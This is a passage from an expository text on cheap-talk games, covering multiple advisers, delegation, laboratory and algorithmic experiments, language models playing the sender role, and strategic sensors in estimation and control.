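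This works only under strict conditions. If both advisers wanted 10 more for each project, they would agree with the client only about the split, so the client could trust neither of them about the total. The client must also know the exact direction of each bias. If adviser 1 has even a slight preference for A over B, any exact report about the split is not credible, for the same reason that a small bias rules out exact honesty with one adviser.

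The reports can also contradict each other. If adviser 2 gives a total of 100 and adviser 1 says that A deserves 120, one of them must have lied, but the client can't tell who, and a response that punishes one may reward the other. Battaglini avoids this by letting the state be any point on an unlimited plane, so that every pair of reports matches a possible state. On a limited set of states, such contradictions can prevent full revelation. The advisers also must not collude. If they agreed to report 70 for A and a total of 110, both would be better off than with the truth.

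More recent work looks at opposed senders who argue over a single yes-or-no decision and incur a cost when they lie. In an example with one sender, a manager proposes a project to a board. If the board approves it, the board gets θ and the manager gets θ + 3, where θ is distributed symmetrically around zero. Each unit of exaggeration costs the manager 1. In the least informative equilibrium of the kind described in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026), the manager claims a value of 1 for every project worth between −1 and 1, and the board approves them all. At θ = −1, the manager gains 2 from approval and the lie costs 2, so below that point the lie would cost more than the manager gains from approval.

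The board may also hear from a second sender, who wants it to reject more often than it would like. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, finds equilibria in which the board always makes the right choice, but they require the board to believe, after an unexpected pair of reports, that one sender deliberately acted against their own interests. Under more sensible beliefs, essentially one equilibrium remains. In it, both senders tell the truth when the right decision is clear enough. In closer cases each sometimes exaggerates, so the board still makes mistakes. If the senders are mirror images of each other, the board sides with whichever report is more extreme.

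Whether the second sender helps depends on which single-sender equilibrium we use for comparison. A sufficiently sceptical board could learn almost everything from the manager alone, and adding a second sender would then make things worse. Sanesi and Vaccari therefore apply the same test for plausible beliefs to the one-sender and two-sender cases. Under that test, the second sender helps the receiver if the two senders are symmetric, or if the second has high enough lying costs. A second sender who can't easily lie still limits how much the first can mislead the receiver, and adds few errors of their own.

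A decision that is better for the board may not be better overall. A project worth −0.5 to the board is worth 2.5 to the manager, or 1 after subtracting the lying cost, so approving it produces a combined gain of 0.5. Sanesi and Vaccari show that total welfare can be higher with a single sender who misleads the receiver than with two competing senders.

### Letting the sender decide

The client could also stop asking for advice and let the adviser set the budget. The adviser would always choose θ + b, so the client's loss would be b², or 0.0025 at a bias of 1/20. This is less than a sixth of the loss under cheap talk, because spending 10 too much every time hurts the client less than spending an amount that is right on average but often far off. Kartik cites a result by Wouter Dessein that in the uniform-quadratic case, delegation is better for the client than cheap talk at every bias where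 cheap talk can convey any information.

Delegation loses this advantage if lies are costly enough. With k = 1/4, the client's loss from listening was only 0.0007. Kartik proves that listening is better than delegating at every bias when k is large enough, and numerical results suggest that 1/4 is enough.

The client can improve on plain delegation by setting a cap. Without one, an adviser whose project deserves 200 would spend 210, more than any project could deserve. Goltsman and colleagues show that for biases up to 1/2, the best cap is 1 − b, which is 190 on the budget scale. Advisers in states up to 1 − 2b choose their ideal action, θ + b, and contribute b²(1 − 2b) to the client's expected loss. The rest choose the cap. They are in states from 1 − 2b to 1, so the cap is exactly right for them on average, and they contribute 2b³/3. The total is

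b² − 2b³ + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

At b = 1/20 that is 0.0023. The cap matters more when the bias is large. At b = 0.3, the client's loss is 0.09 under plain delegation, which is worse than the 0.0833 from ignoring the adviser. Capped delegation reduces the loss to 0.054. Economists had long known that this cap was the best rule without randomness. Goltsman and colleagues prove that random rules can't beat it either, so noise doesn't help a client who can commit to a rule, though it does help a mediator.

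Both forms of delegation require the client to keep a promise. An adviser who sets a budget of 70 has revealed that the project deserves 60, and the client will be tempted to cut the budget. If the adviser expects this, the choice of budget becomes cheap talk again.

The choice between these arrangements also affects what the receiver should make public. Jain and Roy consider a head office that asks a regional manager for advice about capacity. The manager's bias depends on future demand, which neither knows yet, and head office can commission a public study of demand before asking for advice. Head office should publish everything if it uses the best mediator. The loss b(1 − b)/3 rises fastest at small biases, so a mixture of small and large biases gives a lower average loss than a steady bias in between. With a cap, small biases do little harm, and head office may do best to publish nothing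 unless the bias could be large.

Under cheap talk, the best study is often vague. In Jain and Roy's main example, publishing everything would let the manager send five messages when demand is weak but no informative ones when it is strong. With no study, the manager could send three. The best study has two possible reports, and the manager can send four messages after one and two after the other. If head office can commit to a cap in the same example, it doesn't run a study, and its expected loss falls by about 72%.

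For the adviser and the client, letting the adviser decide reduces losses far more than improving their communication does. The table shows the losses at b = 1/20.

| Arrangement | Receiver's loss | At b = 1/20 | Sender's loss at b = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 1/12 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Three-message partition | 1/108 + 8b²/3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Best mediation | b(1 − b)/3 | 0.0158 | 0.0183 |
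| Delegation | b² | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Capped delegation | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 |

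## How people, learning algorithms and language models play the game

All the losses calculated so far assume that the adviser and the client play an equilibrium. Since the 1990s, experimenters have tested this assumption by paying volunteers according to how close the receiver's action comes to a target set for each side. They have repeatedly found that senders reveal less as the bias grows, as the theory predicts, but still reveal more than they would in even the most informative equilibrium. Experimenters call this excess overcommunication.

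### Three laboratory tests

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) ran the first test in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission*. Their game had four states and four actions. The sender could choose from ten messages, each naming one state or a run of neighbouring states, such as "2 or 3". Four senders and four receivers were randomly paired in each of twelve rounds. When the bias was smaller, senders disclosed more and actions matched states more often. According to the survey by Blume and colleagues, several equilibria fitted the data when the bias was small, but none did when it was larger.

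Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, used five states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and nine actions (1 to 9). The sender chose a set of states and the receiver saw one number drawn at random from that set, so the sender could be as vague as they liked. Cai and Wang were mainly interested in a bias so large that babbling is the only equilibrium. Even then, the numbers carried information about the state, and receivers put some trust in them.

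Average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium prediction, although both sides would have earned more if receivers had interpreted the senders' numbers correctly. Candid senders were often paired with receivers who discounted what they said, and trusting receivers were often paired with senders who exaggerated.

In the third experiment, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (*Pinocchio's Pupil*, 2009) also recorded where senders looked on the screen. States, messages and actions all ran from 1 to 5. The receiver earned 110 − 20d^1.4 points when the action missed the state θ by d, and the sender earned the same when it missed θ + b by d. Missing by one therefore reduced earnings by 20 points, and missing by two reduced them by about 53. The bias b was 0, 1 or 2 and varied over 45 rounds. The 60 subjects were students at Caltech.

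With no bias, senders almost always told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 1, the receiver learns only whether the state is 1 in the most informative equilibrium (apart from one that depends on an exact tie). But senders mostly named a number one or two above the true state, so higher messages indicated higher states. With a bias of 2, the receiver should ignore the message and choose 3. Babbling would give zero correlation between states, messages and actions, but the correlations were still around 0.3. Practice moved play only slightly towards equilibrium.

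Overcommunication isn't quite universal. Blume and colleagues mention one experiment in which receivers could buy advice in a market and there was too little communication.

### Thinking only a step or two ahead

One explanation is that people reason about each other, but only for a few steps. Level-k models of this behavior start with a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. Every other player expects a partner who reasons one step less than they do.

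A level-0 client believes every figure, so a level-1 adviser with a bias of 10 adds 10. A level-1 client expects this and subtracts 10, so a level-2 adviser with the same bias adds 20. The table ignores the limits of the budget scale.

| Level | Adviser's claim for a project that deserves 60 | Client's budget after a claim of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 |

Each adviser's claim still rises with what the project deserves, so it is informative. When the scale is short and the bias is large, more senders choose the top number with each further step of reasoning, until they all do and the message carries no information. In Cai and Wang's game, a level-2 sender says "9" in every state, and "9" was by far the most common message. Equilibrium can't explain that choice, because a sender in a babbling equilibrium may use any number.

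Cai and Wang could assign 75% of their subjects to a level or to a "sophisticated" type, who plays the best response to how people actually play. Few were at level 0. Wang and colleagues classified 18% of their senders as level 0, 25% as level 1, 25% as level 2, 14% as sophisticated and 18% as playing the equilibrium.

The eye movements fit this account. Senders spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true state as at those for any other state. To predict what a receiver will do, a sender has to consider every state the receiver thinks possible, and these senders mostly didn't. Those classified at level 2 also tended to look one action further along the row than those at level 1. Wang and colleagues estimate that a receiver who could see where the sender was looking would have earned 16–21% more.

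### Honesty or limited reasoning?

Perhaps people dislike lying. In Kartik's model of lying costs, senders exaggerate but still reveal a lot. A mixture of level-k senders does the same, so we can't tell from the messages alone whether senders dislike lying or reason only a limited number of steps ahead.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of guilt in senders. If concern for the receiver made senders more honest, those who looked more at the receiver's payoffs should have lied less. With a bias of 2, they lied more, with messages that were 0.88 away from the truth on average, compared with 0.71 for the other senders. Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, but either guilt or mental effort could explain this.

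In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) designed an experiment to separate the explanations. In its main game, the state is blue or green with equal probability. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| Receiver's action | State is blue | State is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The sender can say "blue", "green" or "either". If the receiver believed the sender's reports, a sender who saw green would get 10 for saying "green" and 30 for saying "blue". In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver always chooses Z.

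Lafky and colleagues added three features to this game.

- The same people also reported private information to the experimenters, with no receiver involved. Someone who dislikes lying should be honest in both settings, but honesty in this task did little to predict honesty in the game.
- Players knew whether the current round would count towards their opponent's pay. Concern for the opponent should matter only in rounds that did, and Lafky and colleagues found no sign that it affected communication.
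- Two people shared each role and exchanged opinions on how to play, which revealed what they expected the other side to do. Few senders had the beliefs that equilibrium requires, but the vast majority chose the best message given the beliefs they had.

Much of the honesty was therefore strategic. A sender who sees blue and thinks the receiver will believe them expects to earn 80, the highest payoff in the game, by telling the truth.

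Simplifying the game also helps to separate the explanations, since it should make reasoning easier without making lies more acceptable. In *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication of Wang and colleagues' experiment in Taiwan, the same subjects played with five states and with three. They overcommunicated again, but play was closer to equilibrium with three states.

Dislike of lying still seems to play some part. Blume and colleagues describe a statistical model by Daniel Wood that includes both this dislike and limited reasoning. Wood found that both matter, but limited reasoning matters more. In another experiment they describe, a leader knew whether a state was low, intermediate or high, and did better in the intermediate state if followers couldn't tell it from the high one. When only precise messages were available, leaders often called an intermediate state high. When they could be vague,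 they were vague in the intermediate state and precise in the other two. Followers could therefore have inferred the intermediate state from a vague message, but they failed to do so.

Level-k models also make some inaccurate predictions. When two senders with privately known biases reported a number to one receiver, they exaggerated more as the rounds went on, but far less than the level-k model predicted.

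Receivers seem to stay credulous longer than inexperience would explain. In a market experiment where sellers knew an asset's quality and could describe it freely, buyers often paid more than the asset was worth, which was the main reason more trades took place than without talk. In a game with three states and five actions, one type of sender still got their favourite action every time in the last five of forty rounds, though no equilibrium allows it. Blume and colleagues call this "sucker behaviour". The level-k model, which includes credulous receivers, describes it well, but the model is usually justified by assuming that people are new to the game, which is no longer true after 35 rounds.

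People also struggled with the two-sender arrangement, in which each sender reports only on the aspect where they agree with the receiver. In an experiment by Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson, this worked reasonably well when each sender agreed with the receiver about one of two quantities. But when they agreed only about a combination of the two, such as the total of two budgets, the senders no longer revealed all the information and exaggerated in the direction of their bias.

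### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) replaced the people with two simple learning programs. Each keeps a table of how well its options have done so far. The sender's table has an entry for every pair of state and message, and the receiver's has one for every pair of message and action. Each program usually picks the option with the best record but sometimes tries others, and it doesn't store individual past rounds. The messages have no meaning at the start.

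The standard version had six evenly spaced states from 0 to 1, six messages and eleven actions, with quadratic payoffs. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of many biases between 0 and 0.5. The programs nearly always settled on an equilibrium in which the sender divides the states into intervals.

The states are 0.2 apart, so full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, half that gap. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium. Between those values, the programs settled on either the best equilibrium or the second-best. At a bias of 0.175, for example, the best equilibrium separates the two lowest states from the other four, and the second-best separates only the lowest state from the rest. The receiver's expected loss is 0.037 in the best equilibrium, 0.067 in the second-best and 0.117 under babbling.

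This is fairly good evidence against the prediction that players will babble. Gordon and colleagues argue that adjustment leads away from babbling, but their argument requires both parties to know an order of the messages in advance. These programs had no such order, yet they always communicated substantially when an informative equilibrium existed.

The evidence that the programs reach the most informative equilibrium is weaker. Full honesty is an equilibrium below a bias of 0.1, but at around 0.05 the programs already played the equilibrium that is best just above 0.1. Their results moved closer to the best equilibrium when Condorelli and Furlan had them experiment more, so the shortfall may partly reflect incomplete learning.

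The main results held with three or nine states and with two other payoff functions. When the sender had only three messages, the programs tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. In one anomalous case, when low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, and the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect the cause is that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions.

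These programs can't be honest or credulous in the way people are, because their messages start out with no literal meaning. They don't overcommunicate, which fits the idea that people overcommunicate because they start from what words ordinarily mean.

People can also develop a code from meaningless symbols, but not reliably. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment on a game like the sexton's, with three states and shared interests. After 60 rounds, only three of the ten groups had a complete code.

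### Language models that add the bias

Unlike these programs, language models start with a language. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the sender's role in the uniform-quadratic game and collected 39,569 responses. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B.

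In each prompt, the model received the state to six decimal places, the bias and the sender's payoff rule, and had to reply with one short message. Some prompts included an instruction to maximise its payoff and others stressed honesty, but the wording had a negligible effect. A statistical decoder took the receiver's place and used the sender's other messages to estimate the average state behind each message.

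The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. The information figures leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its responses. Information is again measured as a share of all there is to know about which of 20 equal bins contains the state.

| Bias b | Information, models | Information, equilibrium | Sender's loss, models (median) | Sender's loss, equilibrium |
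|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 53% | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 33% | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 85% | 22% | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 82% | 18% | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

The models typically reported the state plus the bias, and they didn't divide the scale into intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of θ + b.

When the sender reports the state plus its bias, a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and learn the state exactly, so the report hides nothing even though it looks deceptive. This isn't an equilibrium, because a sender who expected the receiver to subtract the bias would exaggerate more.

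In level-k terms, the models behaved like level-1 senders, who expect the receiver to believe their messages. Human senders often do something similar. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes them as naively adding an amount to the hidden state.

### Telling the models how many intervals to use

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models that the equilibrium divides the scale into intervals, and how many there are. The reasoning models now often stated the correct interval, including its boundaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The other four models essentially never did.

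A model might have calculated these boundaries, or it might have recalled a textbook formula and plugged in the number of intervals it was given. To test this, the researchers gave the models a number two higher than the maximum, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number in 9–35% of its messages and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. GPT-5.5 did this in at most 2% of its messages and otherwise tended to accept the false number, using labels such as "Interval 9". GPT-5.5's success with the correct number therefore doesn't show that it worked out the equilibrium.

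The researchers nearly missed the difference between the two groups of models. Their original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked for plain numbers, but it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the decoder detected only two intervals and 17% of the information.

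The corrected decoder treats each kind of message separately, for example by using the midpoint of a stated interval. From the same messages, it recovers six intervals and 54% of the information, close to the equilibrium figure of 53%. It misses the seventh interval, which is so narrow that only a handful of the 200 test states fall in it. The researchers also checked the wording of each message directly against the correct intervals, without a decoder, and the percentages of correct intervals come from that check.

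They found a second error in the method for counting intervals. The method penalised each extra interval so heavily that it could never count more than two, even for a sender who played the seven-interval equilibrium perfectly.

### Why this doesn't test equilibrium play

Telling the models the number of intervals raised their own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. This happened because the decoder learns what each message means from the sender's own record, so it interprets any reporting rule correctly. The sender is then in the same position as the committed adviser, who does best by revealing everything rather than reporting intervals.

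An equilibrium requires each side to respond to the other. Here the models sent single messages and received no replies, so they had no evidence of whether the receiver believed them and no chance to exploit a receiver who did. The prompts also didn't specify that the receiver knew the bias, as the receiver does in Crawford and Sobel's game. The results show how the models report a number when they have a stated reason to exaggerate, but not whether they would stay honest if lying benefited them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a case where vagueness would have benefited the sender.

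In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small language models played games such as the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with or without exchanging a sentence before each round. The models switched actions between rounds 19% of the time with messages and 64% of the time without them. But these games have no hidden state, so the messages could only be about what the models intended to do.

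A proper test would combine a hidden state with a receiver who responds to the sender's reports. If senders learned to exaggerate more once the receiver discounted their reports, and the receiver adjusted in turn, researchers could see whether the messages became as coarse as the theory predicts.

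## When a sensor has its own interests

A sensor's owner can gain from a wrong estimate. In *Passive Fault-tolerant Estimation under Strategic Adversarial Bias* (Sarıtaş, Dán and Sandberg, 2020), a household with solar panels reports its voltage to the control centre of the local grid, and can sell more electricity if the centre thinks the voltage is lower than it is. *Estimation with Strategic Sensors* (Farokhi, Teixeira and Langbort, 2014) gives the example of a retailer who under-reports travel times on nearby roads so that a traffic app sends more drivers past the shop. An attacker could also break into a sensor whose owner is honest and change its reports.

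In all these cases the sender is the sensor, or whoever controls its reports, and the receiver is the controller that relies on it. The state θ is the true value, and the action a is the controller's estimate. The bias b is the estimate the sender wants minus the true value, so a household that wants its voltage to look 4 volts lower has b = −4. As with the client and the adviser, the receiver's loss is (a − θ)² and the sender's is (a − θ − b)².

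Engineers usually assume the state is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve. Then, if the signal is a linear function of Gaussian variables, the controller's best estimate is linear in the signal, which makes the calculations much easier. But a Gaussian state is unbounded, so there may be no limit on the number of intervals.

### A known bias still leads to intervals

*Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) shows that without commitment, a sensor with a known bias b reports only which interval a one-dimensional state lies in, whatever the state's distribution. Neighbouring estimates must be more than 2|b| apart. This is twice the minimum from the general proof, because with squared losses the sensor's ideal estimate at a boundary lies exactly halfway between the two estimates.

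Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2020) prove in *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* that a Gaussian state has exactly one equilibrium with each finite number of intervals, however large the bias. There are also equilibria with infinitely many intervals. The sensor can therefore always convey something, but it may be very little. Suppose the state has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the sensor wants an estimate that is 1 too high. With two messages, the boundary is at −2.31, so the sensor sends "low" only about 1% of the time. The controller's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.93. More messages would reduce the loss further, but the estimates would be more than two standard deviations apart, so most of the messages would be for states that almost never occur.

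If the state is bounded on one side only, the direction of the bias affects how much the sender can convey. Suppose travel times have an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. A retailer who wants the road to look faster can use any number of intervals in equilibrium. A resident who wants it to look slower can use only a limited number, and can convey nothing if the bias is 5 minutes or more. The resident's reports are most precise at the low end, where travel times have a limit, while the retailer's are most precise at the high end, where they have none.

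Kazıklı and colleagues also show that more intervals reduce both sides' expected losses whenever the density is log-concave, and they give an example of another distribution where this fails. The state is 0 with probability 0.8, and 2, 4, 6 or 8 with probability 0.05 each, and the sender wants an estimate 0.9 too low. One equilibrium has two messages, "0 or 2" and "4, 6 or 8", and gives the receiver an expected loss of 0.59. Another has three, "0, 2 or 4", "6" and "8", and the loss is 0.90. With three messages, the receiver can identify 6 and 8 exactly, but 4 is now grouped with 0, which is much more common.

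When the state has several dimensions, the sensor may be able to report part of it exactly. In an example by Sarıtaş and colleagues, the state is a point in a square and the sensor's bias affects only the horizontal coordinate. The sensor can then report the vertical coordinate truthfully and say nothing about the horizontal one. This is an equilibrium because the two coordinates are independent, so a false vertical report wouldn't change the controller's horizontal estimate.

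### Noise and transmission costs allow linear reports

Real sensors use power to transmit, and their signals pick up noise. Sarıtaş and colleagues add both to the model. The sensor sends a number x at a cost of λx², and the controller receives y = x + w, where w is Gaussian noise. Suppose the state and the noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and λ = 1/4. The following strategies are then an equilibrium without commitment:

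x = θ + 2b and a = y/2 − b.

The controller's rule is optimal because subtracting the offset 2b from y leaves θ + w, and the best estimate of θ is half of that when the state and the noise have equal variance. Substituting this rule into the sensor's loss gives (x/2 − θ − 2b)² + x²/4, plus a constant due to the noise. The sensor minimises this loss by choosing x = θ + 2b.

The controller's expected loss is 1/2, whatever the bias. The exaggeration doesn't mislead the controller, but it raises the sensor's own loss. The sensor's expected loss is 3/4 + 2b², compared with 1 + b² if it never transmitted and the controller expected no transmission. If the bias is greater than 1/2, the sensor would prefer the babbling equilibrium.

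This linear equilibrium requires both noise and a transmission cost, and it disappears if that cost is too high. If the transmission power, the average of x², is P, the sensor can reduce the controller's error to 1/(1 + P) at best. The error therefore falls by at most 1 per unit of power, and if λ is 1 or more, no equilibrium conveys any information.

### A sensor that commits to a rule

A sensor that commits to its rule in advance doesn't need the offset. In the noisy example it sends x = θ, which saves the sensor b² and leaves the controller's loss at 1/2. Without noise or transmission costs, a committed sensor with a constant, known bias reveals everything, as the committed adviser does.

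Commitment makes sense for a device whose code was fixed before it took any readings. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game*, justify it for communication systems in which the transmitter's rule depends only on the statistics of the source and is used repeatedly. Farokhi and colleagues argue that users of a traffic app know it is meant to produce accurate estimates, so it is reasonable to treat the users as leaders. This seems less convincing, because even if users know how the app will respond to a reporting rule, they can still change the rule later.

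Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist, a committed sensor may stay silent if it wants a much weaker response to the state than the controller does. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) finds the same threshold of α = 1/2 for a sensor that wants the estimate to be αθ. A transmission cost λ can keep the sensor silent even when α is above 1/2. With the same variances as before, it stays silent if λ is at least 2α − 1, so at α = 0.6 a cost of 0.2 is enough.

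A sensor that measures several quantities can reveal some combinations of them and hide others. Munif and colleagues use a matrix A that turns the true state into the estimates the sensor wants the receiver to form. They calculate the eigenvalues of I − (A + Aᵀ), after adjusting for the covariance of the state. The sensor reveals the state only along directions with negative eigenvalues.

For example, suppose a sensor measures the independent loads θ_1 and θ_2 on two power lines, each with a variance of 1. It wants the controller to estimate them as 0.7θ_1 + 0.3θ_2 and 0.3θ_1 + 0.7θ_2, which makes the loads seem more equal than they are. These estimates have the correct total but only 40% of the true difference. The eigenvalue is −1 for the total and 0.2 for the difference, so the sensor reports the exact total and nothing about the difference.

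### When the controller doesn't know the bias

A hacked sensor's aims may change from day to day. Farokhi and colleagues therefore treat the bias as a random number whose value only the sensor knows, though the controller knows its distribution. The sensor still commits to a rule, but the rule can now depend on the bias as well as the state.

Suppose the state θ and the bias b are independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We can find the best linear rule as follows.

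1. Let the sensor send y = θ + cb, where c is the weight on the bias.
2. The signal has a variance of 1 + c², so the controller's best estimate is a = y/(1 + c²).
3. The sensor wants the estimate to equal θ + b. Its expected loss is 2 − (1 + 2c)/(1 + c²).
4. This is smallest when c² + c = 1, which gives c ≈ 0.618.

| Signal | Controller's loss | Sensor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| θ + b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
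| θ + 0.618b | 0.276 | 0.382 |
| θ | 0 | 1 |

The sensor wants the controller's estimate to equal θ + b, but it does better by including less of the bias in its report than by reporting θ + b. The controller would treat a report of θ + b as unreliable and discount it by half. Akyol and colleagues prove that the best linear rule outperforms every other rule, including nonlinear and random ones, except those that convey the same information in a different code.

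If the bias has a variance of r instead of 1, the condition becomes rc² + c = 1. The controller's loss is then (1 − c)/(2 − c), which stays below 1/2 however large r is. The controller therefore always gains from listening to a committed sensor of this kind. It would do better if it knew the bias, because the sensor would then reveal everything.

Adding sensors doesn't necessarily improve the controller's estimate. Farokhi and colleagues consider several sensors that report at the same time, each with its own private bias. They allow only linear rules with a constant offset, and in the equilibrium they find, the estimate gets worse as the number of sensors increases. If each sensor instead assumes that the others copy its own rule, the estimate improves as more are added.

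### Reporting repeatedly on a changing state

A controller usually needs a new estimate at every step. *Hierarchical Multi-stage Gaussian Signaling Games* (Sayin, Akyol and Başar, 2016) models a state that changes according to θ_{k+1} = Aθ_k + w_k, where A now carries the state from one step to the next and w_k is a random disturbance. The sensor chooses its rules for all n steps to minimise its total loss, and announces them in advance.

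The sensor has to plan ahead because the controller retains what it learns. Suppose a reading has a variance of 1 and barely changes between two steps. The sensor's target for the estimate is 80% of the reading at step 1 and 10% at step 2. Revealing the reading at step 1 would reduce the sensor's loss at that step by 0.6 compared with silence. But the controller would still have the reading at step 2, which would raise the sensor's loss there by 0.8. The sensor therefore does better to reveal nothing at either step.

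In general, the sensor could choose any function of everything it has observed, which is far too many possibilities to search. Sayin and colleagues simplify the problem by showing that the sensor's expected loss depends only on the covariance matrices S_k of the controller's estimates. A larger S_k means that the controller has learned more. If Σ_k is the covariance of the state itself, these matrices must satisfy

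Σ_k ⪰ S_k ⪰ A S_{k−1} Aᵀ,

where X ⪰ Y means that X − Y has no negative eigenvalues. The controller can't learn more than there is to know, and it can't forget what it has already learned.

The sensor's loss is a linear function of these matrices, so minimising it is a semidefinite programme, which standard software can solve numerically. At least one solution is at a corner of the permitted set. There, the sensor reveals either all or none of the information the controller still lacks in each direction.

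A memoryless linear signal, y_k = L_kᵀθ_k, can do exactly this. It depends only on the current state, and the programme's solution gives the matrices L_k. No rule can do better than the programme's optimum, so the sensor gains nothing from nonlinear rules or past readings. The controller's best response is also linear.

If the sensor and controller had the same aims, the sensor could report only the new disturbance at each step. With different aims this generally isn't optimal, because the sensor may now benefit from revealing something it withheld earlier. Sayin and colleagues extend the results to a controller whose inputs change the plant, which is possible because the sensor can report how the plant would have behaved without those inputs. Their derivation requires the sensor to observe the state exactly, so it doesn't carry over to noisy readings.

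### When the estimator commits first

In security problems it often makes more sense for the control centre to commit first. Sarıtaş and colleagues point out that its estimator is an algorithm, and that it's unrealistic to assume an attacker won't find out how it works. In their model, the control centre therefore chooses a fixed estimator, and the sensor then chooses its best response.

In the model, the state is uniformly distributed. Suppose the state is a voltage between 220 and 240, and the household wants it to look 4 volts lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is a bias of 0.2. If the control centre accepted every report, it would in effect delegate the estimate to the household, and the estimate would always be 4 volts too low.

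The control centre can instead limit which estimates it will use. If it allows two, the best choices are 225.8 and 234.2 volts. If it allows more, the best choices are equally spaced, and its loss falls towards b²(1 − 4|b|/3) as the number of estimates increases. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error.

| Arrangement | Control centre's loss | Typical error | Household's loss |
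|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sensor | 0.0833 | 5.8 volts | 0.1233 |
| No commitment, two intervals | 0.0608 | 4.9 volts | 0.1008 |
| Accept every report | 0.0400 | 4.0 volts | 0 |
| Two permitted estimates | 0.0392 | 4.0 volts | 0.0456 |
| Three permitted estimates | 0.0329 | 3.6 volts | 0.0312 |
| Unlimited number of permitted estimates | 0.0293 | 3.4 volts | 0.0213 |

The improvement over accepting every report must come from excluding extreme estimates, because the loss keeps falling as the levels get closer together. Sarıtaş and colleagues attribute the improvement to the separate levels instead. As the gap between levels approaches zero, the household can choose any estimate from 224 to 236 volts, and only the lower limit matters because the household never wants to exceed the upper one. This is the same as capped delegation, except with a floor instead of a cap. Commitment is also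 easier to believe here than with the client, since an installed estimator won't change its response after seeing a report.

If the control centre doesn't know the bias, the sensor becomes much less useful. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. With two permitted estimates, the control centre's best choices are only 3.3 volts apart, at 228.3 and 231.7. Its average loss is 0.0764, not much lower than if it ignored the sensor.

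Keeping the bias secret can hurt the sensor too. With two permitted estimates, a sensor with a bias of size 0.2 loses 0.0819 if the bias is secret and 0.0456 if it is public. Sarıtaş and colleagues find that the sensor prefers a public bias up to a size of about 0.41. A control centre that doesn't know the bias puts its two estimates so close together that the sensor has little influence.

### How much a controller can extract

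*Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2020) also lets the receiver commit first, but measures how many states the receiver can identify without error. In its example, a reading is low, medium or high. The table shows the sensor's payoff for each conclusion the controller might reach.

| True reading | Controller concludes low | Controller concludes medium | Controller concludes high |
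|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Medium | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| High | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the controller believes every report, the sensor reports a low reading as medium. It may also report a medium reading as high, since it is indifferent between the two reports. In the worst case, the controller identifies only the high readings correctly.

The controller can do better by treating "medium" as "high". A sensor with a low reading then has to choose between "low" and "high", and prefers to report "low". The controller identifies low and high readings correctly but deliberately does not try to identify medium ones.

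Vora and Kulkarni find the best rule in general by drawing a graph with a point for each state. They connect two states if, in at least one of them, the sensor is at least as well off when the controller guesses the other state as when it guesses correctly. The controller can recover a set of states only if no two of them are connected, so the most states it can recover is the number in the largest such set.

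The same method works for a sequence of n readings if the sensor cares about its average payoff. Vora and Kulkarni define the information extraction capacity as the limit, as n grows, of the nth root of the largest number of sequences the controller can recover. If each reading can take three values, a capacity of 3 means that strategic behaviour doesn't reduce the growth rate of the number of recoverable sequences, while a capacity of 1 means that this number doesn't grow exponentially.

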